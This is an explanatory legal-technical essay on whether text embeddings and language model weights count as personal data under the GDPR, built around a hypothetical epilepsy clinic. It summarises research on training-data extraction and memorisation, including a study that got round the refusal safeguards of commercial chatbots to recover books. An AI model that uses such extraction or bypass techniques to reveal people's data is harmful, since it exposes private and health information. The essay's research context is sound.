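- No Linkage: nobody can connect a record with other data about the same person.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data.

A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it relies on the data being tested, could affect that person's rights or interests, and goes beyond what anyone could work out from general knowledge. Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis.

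The clinic's vectors almost always fail the first criterion, because two different letters will hardly ever produce the same 768 numbers. But someone holding a unique, unlabelled vector may still have no idea which patient it belongs to, so the other two criteria matter more.

Someone can also link an embedding to a person by matching it against text they already have. A former partner with a copy of the teacher's letter could embed it and look for the same vector in a leaked file. A match would tell them nothing new about the letter, but it would show that the teacher is in the database. In the EDPB's comparable example, someone works out that Alex's record was among those used to make a dataset about a rowing club, and so learns that Alex is a member. Rowing club membership is harmless, but a match in a file from an epilepsy clinic reveals a diagnosis.

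An embedding may also be personal data if someone can infer a single attribute of a person from it. An insurer that knows which vector came from a teacher's letter can measure how close it is to the vector for "epilepsy" without recovering the rest of the letter. The inference doesn't have to be certain, but the EDPB asks whether it is accurate and reliable enough to distinguish a person and treat them differently, so a technique that barely beats chance would not qualify.

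A vector is not personal data merely because something can be inferred from it, since the conclusion must rely on the person's own data. The EDPB suggests, where possible, producing the data again without the person's record and checking whether the same conclusion follows. For example, anyone could guess that a letter from an epilepsy clinic mentions seizures, but the conclusion that a particular patient had a seizure while driving would no longer follow if her letter were removed.

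### The same vectors in four places

If the clinic keeps each vector next to a patient number, the vectors are personal data for the clinic. It has already identified the patient, so it doesn't need to consider which means of identification are likely to be used. Similarly, a temperature of 38.2 °C doesn't identify anyone by itself, but it is personal data when it appears in a patient's chart.

The clinic's search would not work if the vector beside the patient number were only noise. This answers the best objection to the first premise, that only the number is personal data. The clinic should also assume that the vector is health data, because it reflects what the letter says about the patient. Article 9 protects health data as it does biometric data.

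On the EDPB's view, the vectors are also personal data for the database company, as long as it acts on the clinic's instructions. It then has a processor's duties, such as keeping the vectors secure and telling the clinic about a breach. If the company decided to use the vectors for its own purposes, such as improving its index for other customers, its own ability to identify patients would help determine whether they were personal data for it.

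The company's best objection still rests on *SRB*. That objection would rarely help a company whose customers use public encoders, because the company could run the encoder itself and might well be able to identify patients from the vectors. The dispute matters more to a company that receives only encrypted vectors.

Suppose a thief copies only the vectors, without any codes, names or letters. For the clinic, this is still a loss of personal data, because the vectors were personal data when the clinic held them. Whether they are personal data for the thief depends on the fourth premise. If the clinic used a public encoder and cut its letters into short chunks, some containing names, the thief can probably recover a few of those names at modest cost, which makes the file personal data. The case is much weaker if the chunks are long and contain no names, because the thief may recover little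 more than the letters' topics.

The clinic's best counter-argument comes from an example in the EDPB's guidelines. A research institute holds a table of diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. The institute accepts that the table could leak, but considers it extremely unlikely that people who know the patients would receive the leaked data, so it leaves those people out of its assessment. By the same reasoning, the clinic could leave out the teacher's colleague, the person best able to recognise her.

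The reasoning applies poorly to vectors that contain names, because a thief who recovers a name doesn't need to know the patient to identify them. It is also weak once a thief posts the file where anyone can download it. But it is persuasive for long chunks without names, and a clinic that removed names before computing its vectors could reasonably rely on it.

The hardest of the four cases is an independent university researcher who has the vectors but lacks the encoder. After *SRB*, the vectors can be anonymous for her even though they remain personal data for the clinic. She can group them and count the groups, but she can't embed a guess and compare the result with a vector. The vectors are anonymous for her only if she has no reasonable way of getting that ability.

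Someone who holds a clinic's embeddings usually has a way to identify the people they came from. If the clinic used a public encoder, she can download it in minutes or pay a few dollars to use it, so it matters little that she doesn't have it today. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) counts methods that other parties control, such as decryption, as ways of identifying someone indirectly, as long as the holder is reasonably likely to use them. Withholding the encoder's name would not help much, since she could probably work it out.

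The clinic would have a much better case if it trained its own encoder and kept it private, removed names and unusual details from the letters before embedding them, and left out dates and codes that match other records. It should also send only a few thousand vectors, which is fewer than the known translation attacks need, and be satisfied that she will not pass them to somebody better equipped. Until all of this holds, the clinic should not call the vectors "anonymous" or "de-identified" in its privacy notice. The EDPB says controllers should avoid these terms while people remain identifiable.

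### A recommender's user vector

Streaming services and shops often compute one vector for each user and one for each item. To predict how much a user will like a film, the service multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For a user with the vector (0.8, −0.3), a thriller at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.72 − 0.03 = 0.69 and a romance at (−0.2, 0.9) scores −0.16 − 0.27 = −0.43, so the service recommends the thriller. The service adjusts the user's vector as they watch more.

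Such a vector is personal data even if the service knows the user only by a random identifier. The service creates it to treat this user differently from others. That purpose satisfies the second premise, and the different treatment meets the EDPB's idea of identification, which satisfies the third. The EDPB counts data clearly used to evaluate or influence a specific individual among its simple cases, which don't require working through the three criteria.

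The main legal objection is that, under *Breyer*, an embedding may be personal data only if there is a way to learn the user's actual identity. A service that holds an email address or payment details already has one. A service that keeps a vector only for a single visit, with no account or lasting identifier, could make a stronger objection.

If two parents and three children share one television profile, its vector blends five people's tastes and may describe none of them well. It could still affect what each of them sees, and the EDPB accepts that a device's identifier can identify the person who uses it. But it's unclear which of the five this identifier would identify. The problem hardly arises for a phone that only one person uses.

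Deleting the identifier does not necessarily make a user vector anonymous. Anyone who has the film vectors can compute the user's predicted score for every film and rank the films. The ranking is a profile of the person's tastes, which an attacker could compare with public reviews to try to identify them, much as researchers did with Netflix's ratings. This would be less reliable than comparing real ratings, because predicted scores smooth out the unusual choices that make people recognisable.

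### An average over many people

If the clinic averages the vectors of 2,000 letters, one from each patient, and publishes the result, the average is normally anonymous because it describes what such letters tend to contain and no longer relates to any one patient. The EDPB gives the example of the statement "green is a popular colour". Someone may infer from it that Connor likes green, but the statement isn't about Connor.

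One patient's effect on the average is easy to calculate. If m is the average of the other n − 1 vectors and m′ is the average after adding the patient's vector v, then:

m′ − m = (v − m) / n

With vectors of length 1, the difference can't be longer than 2/n, which for 2,000 patients is 0.001. That sounds negligible, but the same equation lets anyone who has both averages solve for the patient's vector:

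v = n × m′ − (n − 1) × m

If the clinic publishes a new average each time a patient joins, a reader can recover that patient's vector. The EDPB describes the same method with salaries. A company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that five of them earn €480,000 together, so the sixth earns €70,000.

Rounding can prevent this for a large group. If the clinic rounds each entry to three decimal places, the subtraction for 2,000 patients can be off by about 2 per entry. A typical entry of a 768-number vector is around 0.04, so the recovered vector would be mostly noise. For five patients, the error is at most 0.0045, so rounding gives almost no protection. At the full precision computers usually use to store such numbers, the subtraction works even for thousands of patients.

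Some database indexes that sort vectors into buckets also store averages of this kind, one per bucket, even when nobody plans to publish them. If a bucket holds only one vector, its average equals that vector, so an operator that deletes the individual vectors but keeps the index may still have a patient's vector.

### Text embeddings before regulators and courts

There is little specific guidance on text embeddings. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection in the context of LLM-based systems* (February 2026) list the documents a retrieval system fetches among the data that may be personal. They also warn that poorly secured connections to such systems may expose private information, and mention risks in how text is represented, but they do not address whether the vectors are personal data. The closest EDPB material covers AI models that reveal facts about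 someone when queried and pseudonyms computed from device settings, and a vector database has something in common with each.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a text embedding is personal data. A court could reason from the biometric cases, where a vector counts because it can produce a match, or from *SRB*, where the answer depends on what the particular holder can do. For the clinic and its database company, both approaches give much the same answer if the encoder is public. They could give different answers for the researcher, whose vectors come from a private encoder and match nothing she has.

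## Whether weights store the data they were trained on

The clinic's fine-tuned model keeps no separate vector for the teacher's letter. Anything it retains about her is in the same weights it uses to write every other letter, where nobody can look it up. Researchers therefore examine what a model writes, or the probability it assigns to a text they already have. They use "memorisation" to mean several things, and a model can show one without the others.

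### Four things called memorisation

A model has verbatim recall of a passage if some prompt makes it write the passage word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of recall. A passage is discoverable if the model writes it when given the words that precede it in the original text, and extractable if an attacker who has never seen the training data can get the model to write it. For example, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to write out a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

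Near-verbatim recall allows small differences. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts an output as near-verbatim if it is within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one element. For one passage, the model had no measurable chance of producing the exact words but an 86 per cent chance of coming within five edits. Most of that probability came from a single version with one difference. A test for exact matches would have missed the passage, but a one-word change would matter little to a patient whose letter the model reproduced.

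A model can encode a fact about a person without storing any particular wording of it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) uses the term "associative memorisation" for cases where a prompt containing something connected with the person, such as their name, recovers a personal detail. Nolte and colleagues give the harmless example of GPT-J, an open-weight model that correctly supplied "Trump" as the surname of the US president. That fact may have come from thousands of documents. The association can also be false, as when a chatbot blamed a German journalist for the crimes he had reported on.

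Counterfactual memorisation is about cause. It measures how much a model's output depends on one training example x:

mem(x) = average p(x) over models trained with x − average p(x) over models trained without x

Here p(x) is the probability that a model gives to the text or fact in question. Suppose that models trained with the teacher's letter give "epilepsy" a probability of 60 per cent after her name, and models trained on the same data without it give 5 per cent. The difference, 0.55, is due to her letter. This comparison closely resembles the EDPB's suggested test of leaving out a person's record, and it requires training the model many times. It can also mislead if the clinic holds 20 letters about the teacher, since removing one may change very little, so a comparison meant to answer a question about a person should leave out everything about her.

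A model can recall passages of a document verbatim without any counterfactual memorisation of that document. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's Phi 4 on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates that was not in its training data. The model reproduced four short stretches of the book, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. It had evidently learned these famous texts from other sources, so Coates's book had no effect on its ability to recite them.

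### Why repetition, size and longer prompts matter

Training adjusts the weights only slightly for one passage, and later adjustments for other texts may partly undo the change. If the passage appears many times, the adjustments accumulate. A larger model has more weights to adjust, so it can probably learn an unusual passage with less damage to its predictions for other texts. A longer prompt makes the model more likely to reproduce the passage because it rules out other continuations. The first three sentences of the teacher's letter, for example, distinguish it from the thousands of other letters that begin with a greeting and a date.

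Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorization rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, of the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and of prompt length. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore increases memorization about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

The GPT-2 study shows how repetition and model size affect what a model reproduces from its training data. That data included one web page that listed many links to the discussion site Reddit, some of them hundreds of times. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times. The medium version reproduced about half as many, and the smallest none. With extra help, the smallest reproduced only the link that occurred 359 times. All these repetitions were on a single page,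 so a text can be repeated many times in the training data even if only one document contains it. Training on the same data several times has a similar effect, and developers often do this when they fine-tune a model on a small collection.

In Cooper and colleagues' tests on Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5 per cent of the book in short stretches when prompted with 50 tokens of the original, and nearly 80 per cent when prompted with 800. The weights were the same in both tests, so a short prompt can leave much memorised text undiscovered. But anyone who can supply 800 tokens of a letter already has most of the letter, so such a test is limited evidence of the risk to a patient.

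### From blurred faces to ChatGPT

In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues published an attack called model inversion on face recognition systems. The attacker picks the name of someone the system can recognise, starts with a blank image and repeatedly changes its pixels to make the system more confident that it shows that person. Unlike embedding inversion, which starts from the vector of one photograph, this attack needs only the model. According to Carlini and colleagues, model inversion produces representative, "fuzzy" pictures. Such a picture may be good enough to identify the person, but it need not match any photograph in the training data. It shows that the model has learned what the person looks like, which a face recognition system must do to work.

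Carlini and colleagues tried to extract exact training examples from GPT-2. They generated 600,000 passages and looked for ones that were unusually easy for the model to predict, for instance compared with a smaller model's predictions or with how well ordinary compression software could shrink the text. They selected 1,800 candidates and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 contained text from the training data. Of these, 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of the recovered text was no longer on the web pages it came from.

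GPT-2 memorised some of its training data even though it did only slightly better on that data than on new text. Many people had assumed that memorisation required a large difference, known as overfitting, but a small average difference can hide a few passages that the model predicts extremely well. GPT-2 also combined memorised material in damaging ways. In one sample, it described a real murder and named the victim of an unrelated shooting as the murderer.

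Earlier counts of training text in model output were low because researchers checked candidates by hand. Nasr and colleagues automated the search for nine models whose training data was public. They generated a billion tokens with each model and searched its training data for runs of at least 50 identical tokens. These runs made up between 0.16 and 1.44 per cent of the output, and each model produced hundreds of thousands or millions of different ones. Matches this long are unlikely to be coincidental. When the researchers compared the training data with later news articles, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations.

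ChatGPT at first looked much safer. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02 per cent of its output tokens belonged to copied passages. Nasr and colleagues then found a way to make it stop behaving like a chatbot, and the rate of copying rose about 150-fold. For $200 they obtained more than 10,000 different training examples. They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal details, such as phone numbers, email addresses, names and birthdays, and checked what they found against a large collection of web text. Memorised personal details appeared in 16.9 per cent of the outputs. When an output seemed to contain personal details, they were real in 86 per cent of cases, so an attacker could usually trust them.

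The 16.9 per cent is a share of outputs from a successful attack, so it does not measure how often ChatGPT revealed personal details in normal conversations, or what share of the people in its training data it had memorised details about.

An examiner can easily underestimate how much a chatbot has memorised. In a further test, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5 per cent of them exactly. The training that turns a language model into a chat assistant had made the passages harder to extract but had not removed them.

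### Whole books in recent models

Most recent measurements use books, because researchers have the complete text to compare with the output and copyright lawsuits have created a demand for evidence. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At every position they took 100 tokens and computed the probability that the model would follow the first 50 with exactly the next 50:

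p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of one correct token, given all the tokens before it. The product shrinks quickly, so a model that gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting all 50 right. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in 1,000 attempts.

That threshold sounds low, so the researchers tested the method on books published after Meta had finished collecting Llama's training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. The most probable one in the novel they describe had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

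The next table shows how much of each of two books consists of passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta. All three models were trained on both books.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
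| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim*. Across a random sample from Books3, it had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages, yet it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average over a whole training set is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has memorised of any one work, and presumably about any one person. Memorisation also doesn't depend on model size alone. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while similarly large models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek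 and Alibaba could reproduce about 4 and 6 per cent.

Cooper and colleagues also regenerated the whole first *Harry Potter* book from six tokens of its opening line. After each stretch of text, the program fed the model's output back to it. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers inserted the next chapter's number, but they supplied no more of the story. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

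Companies that sell access to a model can add filters and train it to refuse. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to get round the safeguards of the Anthropic and OpenAI models, but a direct request was enough for the other two.

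These were the best results for a book that the researchers expected the models to have memorised. They tried 13 books, and most attempts recovered 10 per cent or less. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies, and all four models are now more than a year old. The experiment does show that a commercial service can hold an almost complete book behind safeguards that usually keep it from users. GPT-4.1's 4 per cent is hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, and its weights may have contained more of the book.

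### What the book results mean for personal details

Popular books are an extreme case because the web contains many copies and quotations of them. A clinic's letter about a teacher normally exists in one place, so a large model trained on it once, among trillions of other tokens, probably could not recite it. Fine-tuning a model on the clinic's letters is riskier because the collection is small, training may go through it several times, and letters about the same patient repeat her name, date of birth and diagnosis.

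*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning made models more confident in predicting the personal details they had been shown. With a small Llama model and a set of financial documents, the share of details the researchers could extract differed clearly between seven languages. Fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of extractable details in models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, although these models revealed more than smaller ones before fine-tuning. The clinic can't tell from its model's size alone how many extractable details fine-tuning has added.

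What an attacker already knows matters as much here as it did for embeddings. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) tests both an attacker who knows part of the training text and one who knows little more than the person's name. A curious neighbour of the teacher is like the second attacker, since the neighbour would know her name and perhaps her employer but not the opening of her letter.

A correct answer does not always prove that the model memorised it, because the model may have inferred it from cues in the prompt. If a company forms all its email addresses from first names and surnames, a model can work out an employee's address without having seen it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* therefore proposes to control for such cues when measuring memorisation. Similarly, if the clinic's model writes "epilepsy" after the teacher's name, the examiner should check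 whether it does the same after the name of someone who was never a patient.

### Compressed archive or statistical summary

A whole model is neither a compressed archive, as lawyers who want to bring models under copyright or privacy law tend to describe it, nor purely a statistical summary, as developers tend to describe it. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3.1 70B, at 16 bits each, provide about 0.07 bits for each of its roughly 15 trillion training tokens. Ordinary text needs more than one bit per token even with excellent compression, so the weights can't be an archive of everything. The results for *1984* and *Harry Potter* are just as hard to reconcile with the view that the weights hold only a statistical summary.

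Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, make the main argument for treating memorised text as part of the model. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. If the copy can be extracted, they argue, the weights must encode it, because "there is nowhere else it could be". Nobody can see the copy in the weights directly, but it can be inferred from the model's output, as physicists infer black holes from their effects.

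The economist Tyler Cowen had mocked this kind of reasoning, writing that with a sufficiently precise way of measuring a toothpick, one could "find" any newspaper article in its length, so the newspaper might as well sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the measuring instructions would then have to contain the article. They compare this to a program that can "produce" anything because it repeats its input. A language model is different because no prompt will get most texts out of it, and the texts that do come out are longer than the prompt. The later *Harry Potter* experiment strongly supports their reply, because the six tokens in its prompt carry at most about 100 bits, far too few to specify a 304-page book.

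Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, accept that weights carry information about the training data but deny that this makes them a copy. They offer several comparisons:

- An encrypted PDF has all the information of the original, but if nobody holds the key it arguably isn't a copy.
- Someone with enough skill and prior knowledge may be able to restore a deleted file from a hard drive, although the drive no longer stores it in the ordinary sense.
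- Researchers can reconstruct pictures from brain scans, but nobody concludes that the viewer's brain contains a copy of the picture. The reconstruction software has seen many other images and fills in what the scan lacks.

On one view, extracting training text from a model differs from opening a PDF, because the attacker brings knowledge of the text and a determination to find it, while a PDF reader reliably opens any PDF without knowing its contents.

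The encryption comparison works poorly for an open-weight model that can recite a book from its first line, because anyone can download the model and the book's first line isn't secret. The brain-scan comparison is more troubling, since a language model is very good at filling in plausible words. But Cooper and colleagues' tests on unseen books show that this ability achieves little alone. If general skill at writing English were enough, the models should also have reproduced some of the text of the unseen novels.

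Haviv and colleagues' argument is stronger for passages that take a long stretch of the original text and hundreds of attempts to recover. Recovering such a passage is good scientific evidence that the model retains something, but it is little evidence of what an ordinary user would see. Cooper and colleagues largely agree, noting that the law might reasonably require a higher success rate than their threshold of one in 1,000.

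#### If nobody can point to the place

Llama's weights have no row containing the text of *1984* that someone could find, read and delete, as a database administrator can with a patient's record. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disclosure* that this lack of separate records makes it hard to give people access to their data or to correct or erase it.

Nolte and colleagues argue that a model may contain data even if no one can pinpoint where. Computer engineers already accept that a file still exists when a storage system spreads it over several disks so that no single disk holds a readable part. The comparison is imperfect because such a system has an exact map for reassembling the file, while a model has only its tendency to produce certain words after others.

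Extracting a passage from a model can prove that the weights store it, but the passage may still be there if extraction fails. ChatGPT had already memorised the 10,000 passages that Nasr and colleagues later found a way to extract. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann, no known method can guarantee that a model has not memorised something it was trained on. Any conclusion that the clinic's model contains no data about the teacher will therefore be only probable, and will depend on how thoroughly someone has looked.

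### Two rulings in one week

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled within seven days of each other on whether a model's weights store its training data under copyright law. They reached opposite conclusions, though on very different evidence.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty had accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and had dropped that part of its case, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Its main remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model. The High Court rejected this claim on 4 November. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* explains that the judge thought a model could be an "article" under the statute even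 though it is intangible. Training on Getty's pictures had altered the weights, but the weights held learned patterns and features and had never stored the pictures.

The ruling supports the summary view less than it first appears to. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that Getty did not argue that the model was or contained a copy of its works, only that the statute did not require one. The judge therefore did not have to choose between competing accounts of memorisation. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, reports that the model's output may be nearly identical to a training image even though the model does not store the image. Cooper and Grimmelmann would regard such an output as evidence that the model does store it. They cite a photograph of the evangelist Anne Graham Lotz that researchers recovered almost unchanged from Stable Diffusion.

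The Munich case concerned lyrics by nine well-known German songwriters. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for them, showed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court I held that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models behind ChatGPT, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. A case note on the legal news site Mondaq quotes the finding that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". Cooper and colleagues use the same kind of evidence for books.

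Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court found two separate reproductions, one in the model and one in the answer to the user. The EU copyright exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training material but not the lasting copy in the model. OpenAI had also argued that its models store only correlations. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* says the court did not accept statistical storage as a defence when the model output substantial parts of the lyrics, and it held OpenAI responsible rather than the users who typed the requests.

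Hogan Lovells lists appeals as pending in both cases. The judge in London gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because of the "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", according to Tobitt (2025) in the trade paper Press Gazette. Getty's appeal is about whether an "infringing copy" has to be a copy at all, so the court may decide it without any new finding on what weights store. The Munich appeal could address what weights store more directly. The judges who first heard that case saw no need to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025), but a higher court might disagree.

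### Why a copy is not the same as information about a person

Copyright and data protection law cover different aspects of the photograph of Lotz. Cooper and Grimmelmann explain that the photographer's copyright covers creative choices such as lighting, framing and focus, but not the shape of her face or her hairstyle. Data protection law applies to her face but largely not to the lighting. A model that reproduced her face accurately but in a completely different style might therefore contain personal data without infringing copyright.

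Copyright protects expression, not facts. Anyone may state that "the teacher has epilepsy" without infringing the copyright in her doctor's letter, but in a model that fact could be health data about her. A phone number is too short to be a protected work but can still identify someone. A false accusation against a journalist is information about him even though it copies no document. The Munich judges treated copyright and personality rights separately. They dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports.

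A copy may also contain little or no personal data. A story about a fictional wizard, for example, contains little information about any living person. A memorised memoir would be both a copy and personal data, since it reproduces the author's words and describes the author's life.

The US Copyright Act and the GDPR also treat undiscovered ways of recovering text differently. Under the Copyright Act, an object is a copy if someone can perceive the work from it by a method "now known or later developed". Cooper and Grimmelmann compare models to the scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE, which were copies of their texts for centuries before anyone could read them. The GDPR considers only means that are reasonably likely to be used, so a passage that only an unforeseeable future technique could recover might already be a copy but not yet personal data.

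Under the GDPR, the answer can also depend on who holds the weights, whereas lyrics in a model are as much a copy on a university's server as on OpenAI's. The clinic's doctors have the teacher's letter, so they could test their model with its first half. The university doesn't have the letter, and it may have no reasonable way to get the second half.

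## Whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the GDPR applies when the clinic trains a model on its letters, and again when the model writes something about a patient. They disagree about whether the weights are personal data in between, when the weights are only a file on a server. If they are, the clinic needs a legal basis for keeping the file, the university needs one for receiving it, and the teacher can ask what it contains about her. Regulators and scholars have answered "never", "sometimes", "usually" and "it depends on who has the file".

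### The case for "never"

HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, makes the fullest case that a model is never personal data. Before a language model processes the name "Mia Müller", a program splits it into tokens ("M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller") and replaces each with a number. Training then makes some tokens more likely to follow others. For example, "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, though "he" would also complete a German word, *Mühe* (effort). The paper argues that the model has learned a pattern of the German language, and that nothing in it refers to a woman called Mia Müller.

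The CJEU's cases concerned data such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers, which all point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. HmbBfDI concludes that weights do not relate to a person at all, because fragments of words and the relationships between them do not point to anyone. On this view, a holder's means of identifying people make no difference.

The argument about fragments would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores "Mia Müller" as ten numbers, one for each character. The number for "M" refers to nobody, but the order of the numbers makes them a name. The question is whether weights can also fix the order of the fragments. They hardly do so for two fragments alone, because many German names begin with "Mü". But a language model takes hundreds or thousands of earlier tokens into account, and Cooper and colleagues showed that some models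 put whole chapters in the right order. The way a model splits words can't settle whether it does this for a particular person; that requires evidence.

The Hamburg paper's reading of the case law is also narrow. Nowak's exam answers related to him through their content, not as a code that stood for him. The same is true of the comments in *SRB* and the people who wrote them, although that case was decided more than a year after the paper.

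HmbBfDI has a second argument, for models that do reproduce training text. It says a match may be a coincidence, and that extraction takes expertise and time that ordinary users lack. It adds that an attacker needs the original training data to tell a real detail from an invented one, and that bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany. It also points out that the $200 Nasr and colleagues spent on ChatGPT paid only for the queries, not for the experts or for comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

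Coincidence can't explain a book-length match. The point about checking is better, but someone who wants a person's address can check it without the training data, by looking it up or going there. The criminal law may deter people from attacking a company's service, but it is much less relevant to someone who downloads published weights and runs them at home, where there may be no safeguards to get round. The defence is therefore reasonable for some closed services but weak for open-weight models.

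The paper also rejects a comparison between weights and encrypted text, because no key restores the training data completely. That is true, but the law does not require complete recovery. A portrait saved as a JPEG is still personal data, even though the compression permanently discards part of the picture.

#### The comparison with statistics

HmbBfDI supports its position by citing the Danish authority's view that a model resembles a statistical report. That view is right for some models. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of linear regression, whose few coefficients are themselves statistics, computed from summary statistics of the training data.

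Even a regression can reveal one person's data, though. Suppose the clinic fits a formula for patients' daily dose of a drug, with one coefficient for age and one for each occupation, and only one patient is a teacher. The standard method, least squares, will set the coefficient for teachers so that the formula gives her dose exactly, because there is no other teacher's dose to fit. Anyone who knows her age and that she is the only teacher can then calculate her dose from the formula.

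Some models store their actual training records. Nolte and colleagues mention nearest-neighbour classifiers, which decide about a new case by comparing it with stored old ones. A classifier built from patient files therefore contains those files, and the general claim that models hold no personal data is wrong for this common and very old type of model. Brännvall and colleagues place each model on a range from pure statistics to a duplicate of the training data, according to how much it keeps about individual records.

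Germany's digital industry association, BVDW (2025), defends a softer version. It denies that language models "contain" personal data, but says the decisive question is whether identification is actually possible, given the effort, context and means available. It therefore abandons the claim that a holder's means are irrelevant. The association adds that in most scenarios nobody can in practice re-identify private individuals. This may well be true, but it doesn't settle the remaining scenarios, and the EDPB asks about every person in the data.

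#### Hamburg's apparent retreat

The Hamburg authority seems to have abandoned its view that language models are not personal data. Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that it did so in May 2025, at a hearing in Cologne about Meta's plan to train its Llama models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Her evidence is second-hand. It comes from two people who were there, and their accounts agreed, but one was on the side suing Meta, and the official minutes record only that the authority made a statement. Pesch, a law professor, has herself argued against the authority's earlier view since 2023. A judgment from Schleswig three months after the hearing also suggests that the authority changed its position, since it cites the authority in support of a probable breach involving data in the model as well as in the training set.

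### What a model must pass to be anonymous

Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in *Algorithms That Remember* (2018) that a model trained on personal data is sometimes personal data itself. They argued that a model vulnerable to model inversion or membership inference resembles pseudonymised data, because it doesn't seem to be about anyone, but someone with the right additional information can recover facts about people in the training set. On this view, whether a model is personal data depends on how vulnerable it is to these attacks.

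EU regulators have taken a similar approach. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a trained model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, concluded that it does not always do so, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even though its mathematical form differs from the original data.

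The opinion first sets aside models whose purpose is to supply personal data from their training. Its examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice and a model designed to answer questions about specific people with data from its training. These can't be anonymous. For every other model trained on personal data, two likelihoods must be insignificant for each person whose data went into the training:

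- that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model;
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

The assessment covers all means reasonably likely to be used by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never meant to have the model. The developer must show that the model passes. The EDPB says an authority may conclude that the developer has breached its duty of accountability if it can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures. A developer can therefore be found in breach even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

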